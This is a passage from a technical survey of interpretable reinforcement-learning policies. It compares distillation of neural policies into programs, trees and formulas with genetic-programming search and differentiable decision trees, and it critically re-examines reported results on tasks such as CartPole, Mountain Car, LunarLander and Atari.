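NDPS has the same weakness as the corridor example. The network learns to drive before the search for a program begins, and nothing in its training keeps its driving simple enough for a short program to reproduce. Verma and colleagues (2019) call the resulting loss in performance a distillation gap and propose a method, PROPEL, to reduce it.

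PROPEL trains the teacher as a correction to the current program. The combined policy is

```
action = program(s) + λ * network(s)
```

where λ is a small constant. If the program outputs an acceleration of 0.30, the network outputs 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the car accelerates by 0.35. PROPEL holds the program fixed and trains the network until the combination earns a higher return. It then fits a new program to the combined policy with a DAgger-style loop, and starts again with a fresh network around the new program. At the end it returns only the program. Since each teacher is the previous program plus a limited correction, the next program never has to copy something wildly different from what the language has already expressed.

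Verma and colleagues report that PROPEL significantly outperformed earlier methods for learning programs on three control tasks, including car racing. They also prove that errors from imperfect copying in each round don't accumulate. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the policy, which is a strong assumption for car racing. It also compares PROPEL's programs only with the best program the language can express, so PROPEL can't close the gap if that program drives much more slowly than a neural network.

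Another response to the gap is to copy less of the agent's behaviour at once. In *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming*, Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues (2024) divide the behaviour of a maze-running agent into short stretches and evolve programs that reproduce them. A program succeeds only if it gets every action in its stretch right. The stretches grow longer as the programs succeed. Between rounds, a separate tool finds code that recurs in the successful programs and adds it to the language as new functions, which tailors the language to the agent's behaviour. But the programs explain only parts of a run and cannot yet replace the agent, so Rudin's objection to approximate explanations applies to them. Eberhardinger and colleagues aim to produce a program for the complete policy in future work.

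### Training a transformer to write the formula

All of these methods run a new search for each teacher. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) does most of the computation in advance by training a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to turn a table of inputs and actions directly into a formula.

Their teachers are agents in an artificial-life simulation, a grid where they eat grass, reproduce and die when their energy runs out. Each agent has eleven inputs: the grass in four directions and underfoot, other agents in four directions, and its own energy and age. It can move left, up, right or down, or stay put. A network with 300 weights chooses the action, and evolution changes the weights from one generation to the next.

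Training the transformer requires tables paired with the formulas that produced them, but no such formulas exist for evolved networks. Wang and colleagues therefore generated random formulas, ran each one on random inputs, and trained the transformer to recover the formula from the results. They discarded formulas that were longer than 30 symbols, gave invalid actions on any test input, or gave the same action more than 99% of the time, which left 450,100 formulas. Each training table has 64 rows, with eleven inputs and one action per row. An automated search chose the transformer's dimensions, and the final version has 5.4 million parameters.

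For the test, Wang and colleagues ran the simulation 1,024 times, which produced about 5.6 million agents, and kept 243 of them. They dropped agents that died early in a run or at a young age, agents that nearly always took the same action, and agents that chose the action with the greatest energy gain less than 75% of the time. The last filter probably makes the task easier, because a short formula captures behaviour like "go where the food is" well.

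Each of the 243 networks then labelled 1,024 random inputs, half for distillation and half for testing. The main baseline was a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of formulas by selection, crossover and mutation, with time limits from 5 seconds to 45 minutes. The transformer took an average of 0.63 seconds per agent, or 4.08 seconds when it tracked five candidate formulas during generation. In both settings, its average accuracy on the test inputs was higher than the genetic algorithm's at every time limit.

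Those times exclude training the transformer, which took 28 hours on one data-centre graphics processor, with 14.5 for the architecture search and 13.5 for the final model. If the alternative takes 45 minutes per agent, the transformer saves time overall only after about 37 agents. It would not be worth training for a single policy, and a task with different inputs or a different language would need a newly trained transformer.

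Wang and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent from a preliminary experiment that lived for 434 steps. The transformer wrote:

```
argmax(grass left, grass up, grass right, age)
```

"Argmax" gives the position of the largest value in the list, and positions one to four stand for left, up, right and down. The agent thus goes left, up or right, whichever way has the most grass, unless its age (scaled between 0 and 1) exceeds all three grass readings, in which case it goes down. The formula matches the network on all but 3 of 512 test inputs. In all three, the network went right, while the formula went left twice and up once.

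The formula is a compact summary of 300 weights. Oddly, the agent ignores the grass below it and moves down for a better view when it is old or hungry. The second half of that reading is a guess, since the formula only compares age with grass.

The error rate of 3 in 512 comes from random test inputs, not situations from an agent's life. With independent random inputs, age is the largest of the four values a quarter of the time. A real agent's age starts near zero and rises, so early in life it is hardly ever the largest value if any grass is in sight. The random-input error rate would mean two or three wrong moves in 434 steps. The rate in states the agent visits could be higher or lower, and DAgger was designed to deal with this difference.

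Wang and colleagues call the formula "readily understood" and argue that even a tree with five tests would be harder to understand, because people would have to trace it path by path. They did not test either claim on people.

Agents also used distillation inside the simulation. Every 25 steps, an agent with enough energy turned its network into a formula, used the formula to label 32,768 random inputs, and retrained its network on them. It also sent the formula to another agent, which retrained its own network in the same way. In a small world, agents that did this lived longer. But in that experiment the language contained only one formula, "go where there is most grass", so what the agents passed on did not depend on what they had learned. In a larger world with the full language, the benefit disappeared. Distillation also used none of the agents' energy, although thinking uses energy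 in this world. If agents had needed energy to run the 5.4 million parameters, they would have died after one use.

### High fidelity and low return

The usual measure of a copy is fidelity, the share of states in which the student and teacher choose the same action. The corridor example shows that fidelity can mislead in theory, and *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports a case where it misled in practice.

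Qian and colleagues trained networks on LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land gently between two flags. The inputs are eight physical quantities, such as height, speed and angle, and the four actions are to do nothing or fire the left, main or right engine. The team recorded the networks' behaviour and used behaviour cloning to fit three kinds of student: a decision tree, logistic regression and linear regression. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and takes the action with the highest sum, as the nine-number policy for the car in the valley does. Linear regression predicts the action's number by computing one weighted sum and rounding it.

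For a teacher trained as a deep Q-network (DQN), the results were:

| Student | Fidelity | Share of the teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The tree copied more of the teacher's actions than logistic regression did, but earned less than half of the return. Logistic regression earned almost twice as much as the teacher. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one.

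When a student beats its teacher this clearly, its mistakes happened to help, which happens more easily when the teacher is weak. Qian and colleagues count this DQN among their weaker agents. Small differences also look larger when expressed as percentages of a small return. With a teacher trained by PPO, another common algorithm, logistic regression kept 99.1% of the return and the tree 81.8%. In both cases the students learned only from states the teacher visited, so DAgger might have helped the tree recover from its own errors.

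Linear regression did very badly, with −258.1% of the PPO teacher's return and −1,471.0% of the DQN teacher's, because of how the actions are numbered. The left engine is action 1, the main engine 2 and the right engine 3, so when the evidence is split evenly between left and right, the student averages them to 2 and fires the main engine.

In two Atari games, by contrast, the trees earned about 99% to 103% of the return of their DQN and PPO teachers. A third teacher took the same action at every step in both games, so the tree that copies it has a single leaf and perfect fidelity, which is little evidence that distillation works. The Atari trees also test 16 numbers produced by a neural network, with conditions such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81", and nobody knows what feature 13 means. Qian and colleagues print trees cut off after three levels to make them readable, but the scores are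 for the full trees.

Ringer and Tokic compared ten trained networks with trees fitted to them, allowing up to 1,024 leaves. These are five of their average returns:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −101 | −102 |
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On LunarLander, a student again outperforms its teacher. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted and that simplifying it helped, though they did not test this. The large losses are on the two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and Ringer and Tokic attribute them to the limit on the number of leaves. That is plausible because each leaf holds one fixed combination of motor commands. A tree with 1,024 leaves can therefore produce at most 1,024 combinations, while the network can vary its commands continuously.

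A tree that performs as well as the network may still be much bigger than the task requires. The trees for Mountain Car grew to as many as 340 leaves, although a single slanted boundary or a two-line rule is enough to get the car up the hill. CART keeps splitting to copy details of the network's behaviour that don't affect the return.

### When the inputs are wrong as well

Most of these students received accurate inputs from a simulator. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, tested what happens when a neural network has to find the objects first. In their agents, called SCoBots, a detector finds the objects on an Atari screen, fixed functions compute relations such as distance and speed, and a policy chooses the action from those relations. They trained this policy as a neural network and then used a tool called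 ECLAIRE to turn it into if-then rules, which decide by majority vote.

The table shows average scores in Pong. The maximum is 21, random play scores −20.7 and a human scores 9.3. The policies used either all the relations or a reduced set, and the networks had one or two hidden layers.

| Policy | Source of objects | All relations, two layers | All relations, one layer | Fewer relations, two layers | Fewer relations, one layer |
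|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | True positions | 17.4 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 14.6 |
| Rules | True positions | 4.8 | −15.8 | 15.0 | 10.6 |
| Network | Learned detector | 16.8 | 5.4 | 16.8 | −1.0 |
| Rules | Learned detector | −7.6 | −3.2 | 14.4 | −3.8 |

With the learned detector, the rules' score dropped from 4.8 to −7.6 in one configuration and from 10.6 to −3.8 in another. The best configuration barely changed, from 15.0 to 14.4, and the worst improved from −15.8 to −3.2. The scores are averages over only five episodes and vary a lot (the −7.6 has a standard deviation of 9.2), so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

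In the table's last column, the network's score fell from 14.6 to −1.0 with the detector, so most of the rules' drop there came before extraction. Extraction lowered the score by 8.6 to 32.8 points when the policy used all the relations, and by 2.4 to 4.0 points when it used fewer. For Pong at least, cutting the inputs before distillation seems to matter more than having perfect object positions.

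The results were different in Boxing, the other game, where the best rules scored 91.2 out of 100 with true positions and 51.8 with the detector. Both sets of rules used all the relations. The network's score also dropped a lot with the detector, which Grandien and colleagues judge too inaccurate for competitive play in Boxing.

They also acknowledge that the extracted rules are hard to interpret. There are many of them, each with many conditions, and rules that call for different actions can apply at once. To predict what the agent will do, a reader has to find all the rules that apply and count their votes.

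### Walking robots

A policy for a four-legged robot is harder to distill because it has to coordinate all the joints many times a second, and a few bad commands can make the robot fall. Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, distilled networks that make a simulated Unitree A1 robot walk, trot, pace and bound. Training each network took 205 hours of simulated time, but the data used to distill it covered only 10 minutes.

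Ordinary DAgger produced unstable gaits, so Acero and Li had the teacher and student share control during data collection. The teacher chose every action at first, then every second one, then every third, until it chose only one in eight. This gradually exposed the student to the results of its own mistakes, while the teacher still acted often enough to keep the robot from falling.

Acero and Li fitted three kinds of student. A gradient boosting machine adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. An explainable boosting machine adds up separate curves for single inputs and some tables for pairs of inputs, all of which people can plot. The third is a formula of up to 90 terms, found by genetic search. They scored the students by R², where 1 means a student reproduces all the variation in the teacher's commands and 0 means it does no better than always giving the average command.

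| Student | R² over the four gaits | Controlling the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting machine | 0.95 to 0.99 | Stable |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.96 to 0.99 | Stable |
| Formula | 0.66 to 0.73 | Fails within a few strides |

The boosted models, running without the teacher, matched or slightly beat the networks, and the best of them earned over 10% more reward at walking. The formulas did well only when the teacher chose some of the actions. When it chose every second action, the formulas beat the teacher by 12% at pacing and 10% at bounding, but their performance collapsed as the teacher's share of the actions shrank.

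The formulas may have failed because the search was too short or because the set of operations was too limited. Acero and Li ran the genetic search for 20 iterations per fit and say that more iterations might help but would take a long time. The formulas could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication, powers, sine and tanh (a smooth S-shaped curve). With no if-then operation, the sudden changes when a foot touches the ground are awkward to express, whereas a decision tree can express them with one test.

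The models that worked are also the long ones, but their structure lets Acero and Li rank the inputs by importance for each joint. In the gradient boosting machines, the top input was usually the previous command to one of the joints. Smooth movement would produce that result in almost any gait, so a reader learns that each command resembles the last one but learns little about how the robot keeps its balance.

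## Evolving a symbolic policy directly

Distillation needs a trained network to copy, and the closest copy can be a poor policy, as the corridor with the trapdoor showed. Researchers can instead search the policy language for whatever earns a high return, with no teacher. The usual method is genetic programming, which tests a population of random formulas or programs and builds new ones from parts of the best. (It can evolve reward functions in the same way.)

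### One generation

Genetic programming treats a formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and inputs or constants at the tips. A subtree is any branch together with everything that hangs from it. The procedure is:

1. Generate a population of random formulas.
2. Let each formula control the agent for a few episodes, called rollouts, and average the returns. This average is the formula's fitness.
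3. Choose parents, favouring the fitter ones. In tournament selection, the computer draws a few formulas at random and takes the best of them.
4. Cross pairs of parents by swapping a random subtree of one for a random subtree of the other.
5. Mutate some formulas by replacing a subtree with a new random one, or by shifting a constant slightly. (In some newer methods, a language model writes the changes.)
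6. Go back to step 2 with the new population.

This illustration uses invented returns for CartPole, where the maximum return is 500. The policy pushes the cart right when the formula's value is above zero and left otherwise. In the formula, "spin" is the pole's angular velocity, and a token is one input, constant or operator.

| Formula | Tokens | Return | Return minus 3 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
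| position | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 8 × angle | 3 | 42 | 33 |
| angle + spin | 3 | 440 | 431 |
| angle + spin + position × (angle − 0.1) | 9 | 452 | 425 |

The longest formula has the highest return, but its six extra tokens add only 12 points over "angle + spin", so any penalty above 2 points per token gives "angle + spin" the highest score. Without a penalty or a size limit, formulas tend to fill up with parts that do little or nothing, a problem known as bloat.

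If the parents are "angle + spin" and "8 × angle", and crossover swaps the "angle" in the first for the whole second formula, the children are "8 × angle + spin" and "angle". The 8 made no difference in its old formula, because 8 × angle is positive exactly when the angle is. In the new one, it makes the angle count eight times as much as the spin. If this child earns 500, its penalised fitness is 485 and it takes the lead. Mutation might then change the 8 to 8.4.

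A real run produced almost the same rule. In *Découverte de Politiques Interprétables pour l'Apprentissage par Renforcement via la Programmation Génétique*, a report on an internship at the French institute Inria, Videau (2021) evolved a CartPole policy that pushes right when spin > −8.44 × angle. The policy earned the maximum score of 500.

### Evolution against imitation

Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) compared evolution and distillation directly in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*. They worked at Siemens and had in mind gas and wind turbines, whose operators would not want to test thousands of random formulas on them. Their method, GPRL, needs only records of how the system has behaved. It trains neural networks on these records to predict how each action will change the state, then runs every candidate formula in this learned model.

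The experiments used three tasks. The first two were Mountain Car and pole balancing, each with a continuous force and a model learned from 10,000 random steps. The third was the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated plant in which the policy adjusts three controls to keep down fuel consumption and wear. The policy can observe only six quantities at a time, so the formulas could use the last 30 readings of each, 180 inputs in all.

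Each formula had a complexity score, the sum of points for its parts. Inputs, constants, plus, minus and times added 1 point each, division added 2, "and", "or", tanh and absolute value added 4 each, and "if" added 5. A formula could have a score of at most 100 and a tree depth of at most 5. Scored the same way, the neural policies for the three tasks had totals of 1,581, 2,471 and 43,617.

In each new generation, 45% of the formulas came from crossover and 30% were entirely new. Hein and colleagues found that large populations with many new formulas were less likely to settle early on a mediocre one. GPRL also simplified some formulas automatically, for instance by replacing a sum of two constants with a single constant.

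For distillation, genetic programming used the same building blocks but tried to reproduce the neural policy's actions. Its populations were ten times as large, and it had 70,000 to 100,000 recorded decisions to copy. Hein and colleagues ran each method ten times per task and tested the resulting policies on the original simulators rather than the learned models. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

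| Task | Network, in the model | GPRL, in the model | On the original simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 41.0 | Median 41.8 from complexity 5 up | GPRL slightly ahead of imitation |
| Pole balancing | 27.1 | Median 27.5 or less from complexity 13 up | GPRL well ahead of imitation, and ahead of the network from complexity 11 |
| Industrial Benchmark | 165.5 | Median worse, one run slightly better | Imitation breaks down; GPRL beats the network from complexity 11 |

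The networks usually did better than the formulas inside the learned model but worse outside it on the two harder tasks. Hein and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to exploit the model's errors, while the formulas were too simple to do so. This favours short formulas when a policy has to be trained on a learned model. It is weaker evidence for using them on tasks with an exact simulator, where there are no such errors.

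The imitation side also used plain behaviour cloning, a weak form of distillation. DAgger might have helped, but when Videau later tried it with evolved formulas on harder tasks, the formulas still performed poorly and became too big to read. Rewarding formulas for both return and agreement with the network brought only a small improvement. The evidence therefore favours searching directly for formulas with high return, at least when the formulas are evolved.

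In pole balancing, the ten GPRL runs also produced similar formulas. These used the same inputs in similar proportions, and often one formula was a multiple of another. For Mountain Car, the simplest policy was a single symbol, "force = velocity". It got the car to the top from every starting point, though more slowly than longer formulas did.

### Keeping several formulas

With a per-token penalty, someone must decide in advance how much return a token is worth. Multi-objective search avoids this by treating return and size as separate goals. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front.

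In the invented CartPole generation, the child "angle" dominates "position", because it is the same size and earns more. The child "8 × angle + spin" dominates the nine-token formula. The front consists of three formulas:

- angle (1 token, return 42)
- angle + spin (3 tokens, return 440)
- 8 × angle + spin (5 tokens, return 500)

A person can then choose from the front after seeing what each extra token buys. GPRL does something similar by returning the best formula at each level of complexity. Videau evolved formula trees with NSGA-II, a standard algorithm that prefers undominated candidates as parents, and compared them with trained networks that were already available. These are five of the ten tasks:

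| Task | Evolved formulas | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | 288 | 269 |
| BipedalWalker | 269 | 299 |
| BipedalWalker, rough ground | 9 | 247 |
| Hopper | 999 | 2,605 |

*Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the related conference paper, likewise describes the results as competitive, especially on tasks with delayed rewards. But the table shows a clear weakness in locomotion. Hopper is a one-legged robot that should hop forwards, but the evolved formulas made it stand still. Standing earns a steady reward, and most small changes to a formula that keeps the robot standing will make it fall over, so selection removes the changed formulas before they can evolve into ones that make it hop.

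Quality-diversity search is meant to prevent this. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, sorts policies into a grid by how they behave and keeps the best one in each cell. For Hopper, Videau used the average angles of the leg and foot and the share of time the robot touches the ground. Each policy then competes only with policies that behave similarly, so a clumsy one can survive long enough to improve. With MAP-Elites, the return on Hopper rose from 999 to 2,152. On BipedalWalker, the return for policies written as lists of instructions rose from 257 to 300, level with the network's. The policies were about as complex as before.

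The disadvantage is that somebody has to choose the behaviours, and the grid grows exponentially with their number. If each behaviour has ten divisions, two give 100 cells and five give 100,000. The grid can also look more diverse than it is. One of Videau's grids for BipedalWalker held 2,483 programs, but only 441 of them gave different outputs on a set of test inputs. Chance variation between episodes had put the same program into several cells.

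### BASIL and its rule lists

Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, applied quality-diversity search to rule lists. Each rule joins one or more tests, such as "velocity > 0", with "and". A policy's fitness is its average return over five episodes minus a penalty for every test. The archive sorts policies by their number of rules and the average size of their thresholds, and new policies descend from the best ones in it. Shahnazari and colleagues compared the results with those of a DQN:

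| Task | BASIL's policy | BASIL's return | DQN's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 rule, 2 tests | 500 | 500 |
| Mountain Car | 5 rules, 7 tests | −88.7 | −108.2 |
| Acrobot | 3 rules, 7 tests | −75.1 | −94.2 |

The policies are even simpler than these counts suggest. This is the one for Mountain Car, with names in place of the input numbers:

```
if velocity > 0:                                     push right
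else if 0.30 < position < 0.60 and velocity > -0.07: push left
else if position > 0.30:                             push right
else if position < 0.60:                             push left
else if velocity > -0.03:                            push right
else:                                                push left
```

The fifth rule can never apply, because the position is at most 0.30 by the time the agent reaches the fourth rule, so the fourth rule always applies. The third rule applies only if the car is rolling back at top speed just below the flag, and it can't pick up that much speed there. The remaining rules amount to one test, "push right if the car is moving right, otherwise push left", which is practically the same policy as Hein and colleagues' single symbol.

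The Acrobot policy can be simplified in the same way. Its first rule never applies, because it requires the fourth input to be below −4, and that input is the sine of an angle, which is never below −1. The second rule contains the same test twice, and the third gives the same action as the default. The policy therefore applies positive torque if the lower link's angular velocity is above 0 and the upper link's is below 0.5, and negative torque otherwise. The size penalty evidently did not remove the dead code, perhaps because the search stops as soon as it finds a good enough policy, which took seven generations for Mountain Car.

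The score of −88.7 also looks too good for the Mountain Car rule. From rest, the rule first pushes left. An energy calculation suggests that the car then reaches the flag on its first run to the right only if it started to the right of about −0.49. Episodes start between −0.6 and −0.4, so about half of them need another swing, which takes dozens of steps. With 200 policies per generation, BASIL had scored about 1,400 candidates on five episodes each, and choosing the highest average favours policies that happened to get easy starts. Retesting the rule on a few hundred new episodes would show how much of its score came from lucky starts.

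Even the one-rule policy is easy to misread. It pushes the cart right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity is above −0.30. Shahnazari and colleagues describe it as acting when the angular velocity is positive, but it can also act when the velocity is between −0.30 and 0.

### The cost of testing every candidate

Genetic programming learns very little from each episode, because it gets only one number for one formula. In GPRL's pole-balancing runs, each of 1,000 generations tested 1,000 formulas from 1,000 starting states, for 100 steps each. That comes to about 100 billion steps per run, which would take a physical cart 79 years at 0.025 seconds per step.

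BASIL solved CartPole in under 4 seconds, compared with 63 for the DQN. Shahnazari and colleagues call it sample-efficient, but it used 5,000 episodes (five generations of 200 policies, with five episodes each), whereas the DQN needed 360. BASIL still finished sooner because running a rule list takes almost no computation and the simulator is fast.

Videau distributes the episodes more efficiently by treating each formula like a slot machine with an unknown payout. A formula's priority for another episode is its average return so far plus c × √(ln t / n), where t is the total budget of episodes, n is the number this formula has had, and c sets how much to explore. Promising and rarely tested formulas therefore get more episodes, which also exposes those that were just lucky. In tests on Mountain Car, this produced better policies from the same number of episodes, and results varied much less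 between runs.

Another remedy is to score individual actions as well as the whole episode. In *Hybrid Genetic Programming and Q-Learning for Behavior Tree Evolution in MicroRTS*, Chikh Touami, Salem and Khelfi (2026) evolved behaviour trees, a kind of decision diagram common in video games, for units in a small strategy game. During each match, whether a unit carries out the action its tree selects depends on a table of learned action values, and the rewards from these decisions count towards the tree's fitness. The best fitness was 26.44, compared with 22.0 for evolution alone.

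That evidence is thin because each method was run only once, and the extra rewards may account for part of the higher score. The table also makes the agent harder to read because the tree no longer determines what the units do, although Chikh Touami and colleagues say the agent keeps its interpretable structure.

Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2024), in *Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution*, avoid most rollouts by using a critic, a neural network that estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. They start from TD3, a standard algorithm that trains a neural policy with the help of two critics, and put an evolved program in place of the neural policy. Every 128 steps, they do the following:

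1. Compute the program's actions in a batch of recorded states.
2. Use the critics to work out which small changes to these actions would raise the estimated return, and apply up to 50 such changes in a row.
3. Evolve programs whose actions come close to the improved ones.

Step 3 is imitation again, but the program now imitates a slightly better version of its own behaviour. PROPEL, the racing method from the last section, also keeps its teacher close to the current program. The critics replace most of the rollouts because they let evolution compare thousands of programs on recorded states without running any of them in the environment.

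In a simple test, a point had to move across a square to a goal in the bottom-left corner without entering a forbidden area in the middle. Guided evolution needed roughly a tenth as many steps as plain genetic programming, but more than ordinary TD3. It still took a lot of computation, about eight hours on 40 processor cores for 15,000 steps.

Deproost and colleagues report policies about as good as TD3's, but two of the four programs they print tend to enter the forbidden area. One of the others chooses its horizontal movement like this:

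```
-cos(cos(y)) if abs(±66.3) > 0 else x
```

The condition is always true, so the rule is just −cos(cos(y)). For y between 0 and 1, this lies between −0.54 and −0.86, so the agent always moves left, a bit faster near the top of the square. The vertical rule has a similar range, so the agent moves diagonally down and left from wherever it is.

Deproost and colleagues say that this program tends to avoid the forbidden area. But by hand calculation, the printed formulas take an agent from (0.8, 0.8) into that area on the third step. A possible explanation is that the printed program differs from the one that moved the agent. To stop small mutations from causing sudden jumps in behaviour, the method picks each operator partly at random and averages ten runs.

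### Playing from the screen

Formulas over raw images are hard to find with ordinary arithmetic (see the section on languages). Graph-based genetic programming does better by using operations on whole images and representing programs as graphs instead of trees. In a graph, several operations can share an intermediate result, so a program can filter the image once and use the result in two places. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) credits such methods with producing small, interpretable policies for continuous control as well.

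Berghegger, De La Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Interpretable Visual Control Policy Search and Synthesis*, evolved graph programs for three Atari games. They entered the work for the 2026 Humies, an annual award for results of evolutionary computation that rival human ones, with these scores:

| Game | Evolved, average | Evolved, best | Human average | Best from reinforcement learning |
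|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.5 | 21 | 14.6 | 21 |
| Freeway | 26.1 | 28 | 29.6 | 34 |
| Bowling | 172.2 | 223 | 160.7 | over 200 |

The evolved programs beat the average human in two of three games. However, "human level" is a loose standard, since the human average for Pong is 14.6 here but Grandien and colleagues used 9.3. Three games are also a small sample of the Atari collection.

Evolved Atari policies can also be fragile. The policies in *Interpretable pipelines with evolutionarily optimized modules for reinforcement learning tasks* (Custode and Iacca, 2022) matched opaque methods when the game's timing was fixed, but did worse when the game skipped a random number of frames between decisions. Under fixed timing, a policy can do well with a sequence of moves that happens to work, but random skipping breaks the sequence. Berghegger and colleagues therefore evolved their programs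 under several conditions at once. They also mapped evolution's paths and found strong local optima that kept drawing the search in, much like the policy of standing still in Hopper.

Their entry calls the programs "fully observable and inherently interpretable" and says that someone with expert knowledge could fully explain the agent's behaviour, but it does not report anyone doing so. Videau notes that earlier evolved Atari programs were not always interpretable because they contained so many operations.

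### Survival in an artificial world

The largest comparison by number of trials is in Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. They rebuilt a 1991 simulation in which agents on a 100 by 100 grid look for plants to eat, hide in trees from carnivores, and reproduce. Agents inherit their policies with mutations and can learn during their lives. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent and measured how long each population survived, up to 2,000 steps.

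| | Neural | Programmatic |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | not tested |

Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps. With evolution and learning together, the programmatic populations lasted 202 steps longer than the neural ones (95% confidence interval: 180 to 223).

It is much less clear that it has anything to do with programs. The "program" is a list of two soft rules, each with a condition and a set of preferences over the four directions. The condition takes a weighted sum of all 28 inputs and gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. The agent's choice blends the preferences of both rules according to these numbers. The program has 66 adjustable numbers (28 weights, a threshold and four preferences for each rule), while the neural policy, a single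 layer with 28 inputs and two outputs, needs only 56 weights plus any biases. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo say the rules are "in principle" easier to interpret, but they did not test this.

The result could also arise because two blended rules are more flexible than a single-layer network of a 1991 design. A modern network with a hidden layer would have been a fairer comparison. Evolution also contributed less than the title suggests. Neural agents that evolved without learning did worse than agents that moved at random. The study had no group with fixed random rules, so it can't show how much evolution alone helped the programmatic agents. It mainly supports the claim that soft rule lists learn well in this world.

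### Constants and obscure formulas

Evolution is better at finding the structure of a formula than its constants. GPRL draws new constants from between −20 and 20, but the velocity in Mountain Car never exceeds 0.07 in either direction. Only about one random constant in 300 falls in that range, so a useful velocity threshold rarely turns up by chance. GPRL then adjusts constants by random amounts of around 10% of their value, which is good for fine-tuning but almost never changes a constant's sign. Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic design of interpretable control laws through parametrized genetic programming*, instead adjust the constants by gradient descent, both during evolution and afterwards. They tested this on an oscillator and an inverted pendulum, where the equations of motion are known and a computer can work out how each constant affects the result.

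A size limit keeps formulas short, but some short formulas are much easier to understand than others. One of Videau's policies for LunarLander reads:

```
main engine = -0.37*height - vertical_speed + 0.1   (0 once landed)
side engine = 4*(4*(tilt - x) - horizontal_speed)
```

The main engine fires harder the faster the craft is falling, and lets it fall faster high up than near the ground. The side engine keeps the craft upright and over the landing pad. Videau found two faults by reading the formulas. The main engine's formula doesn't include tilt, so if the craft is upside down, the engine accelerates it into the ground. Neither formula includes rotation speed, so the policy can't recover from a fast spin. Simulations confirmed both faults, which weren't apparent from the policy's average return of 262, close to the network's 269.

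The policy for BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, is about as short:

```
hip 1  = knee 1 angle
knee 1 = knee 1 speed / distance reading 5
hip 2  = distance reading 7 / knee 1 speed - hip 2 angle + body angle
knee 2 = body angle - knee 2 angle
```

Videau admits that it is hard to see from this how the robot walks. The second leg responds to the body's angle, so it probably keeps the robot balanced. But the second hip depends on a term divided by the first knee's speed, and that term jumps from a huge negative number to a huge positive one whenever the knee changes direction. No single joint angle has much to do with walking forwards, whereas height and speed relate directly to landing softly.

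A formula's behavior can also depend on the software that evaluates it. Genetic programming software usually protects operations that could crash the program, for example by returning a fixed value when a formula divides by zero. Videau's best formula for Mountain Car scored 99.3 out of 100 by exploiting the protection against overflow, which multiplied the push about 25-fold when the car was almost at rest. The best formula that didn't rely on this protection scored 97.6. The first formula would be a different policy in a controller with different overflow protection.

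## Training trees and programs by gradient descent

Evolution runs a whole policy and gets back one number, the return, which doesn't show what to change. Gradient descent calculates, for every adjustable number in the policy, whether raising it slightly would make the rewarding actions more likely, then adjusts all the numbers at once. Unlike distillation, it doesn't need a teacher. If it could produce policies that were as good and as readable, there would be little reason to use evolution or distillation.

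An ordinary decision tree doesn't give gradient descent a useful gradient. If a test checks whether the pole's angle is above 0.10 and the angle is 0.05, lowering the threshold to 0.09 doesn't change the result. The gradient is therefore zero and doesn't indicate which way to move the threshold.

### Soft decisions

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced each yes-or-no test with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

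```
yes = 1 / (1 + exp(-steepness * (weighted sum of inputs - threshold)))
```

Suppose a test has two inputs with weights 2 and 1, a threshold of 1 and a steepness of 1. For inputs of 0 and 3, the weighted sum is 3, so the answer is 0.88, or 88% yes. The tree follows both branches and blends the results. If the "yes" leaf pushes left with a probability of 0.9 and the "no" leaf with a probability of 0.2, the tree pushes left with a probability of 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.82. This result varies smoothly with the weights, threshold and leaf probabilities, so gradient descent can adjust them.

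A steeper test makes a sharper decision, which is easier to read but harder to train. At a steepness of 10, the same test is practically a yes-or-no decision, but its slope is about five million times smaller, so training barely changes it.

Silva and colleagues also examined which kind of reinforcement learning suits these trees. In a toy problem with four states and one threshold, Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, had five points where training could settle, only one of them correct. Policy-gradient training, which adjusts the action probabilities directly, had a single such point at 2.465, close to the correct 2.5. They therefore used PPO, a policy-gradient method, though a four-state problem is weak evidence about how larger trees will train.

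### What hardening costs

A soft tree isn't readable, because every test mixes all the inputs and every leaf contributes to every action. Silva and colleagues therefore hardened their trees after training. They kept only the input with the largest weight in each test, made its answer yes or no, and kept only the most probable action in each leaf.

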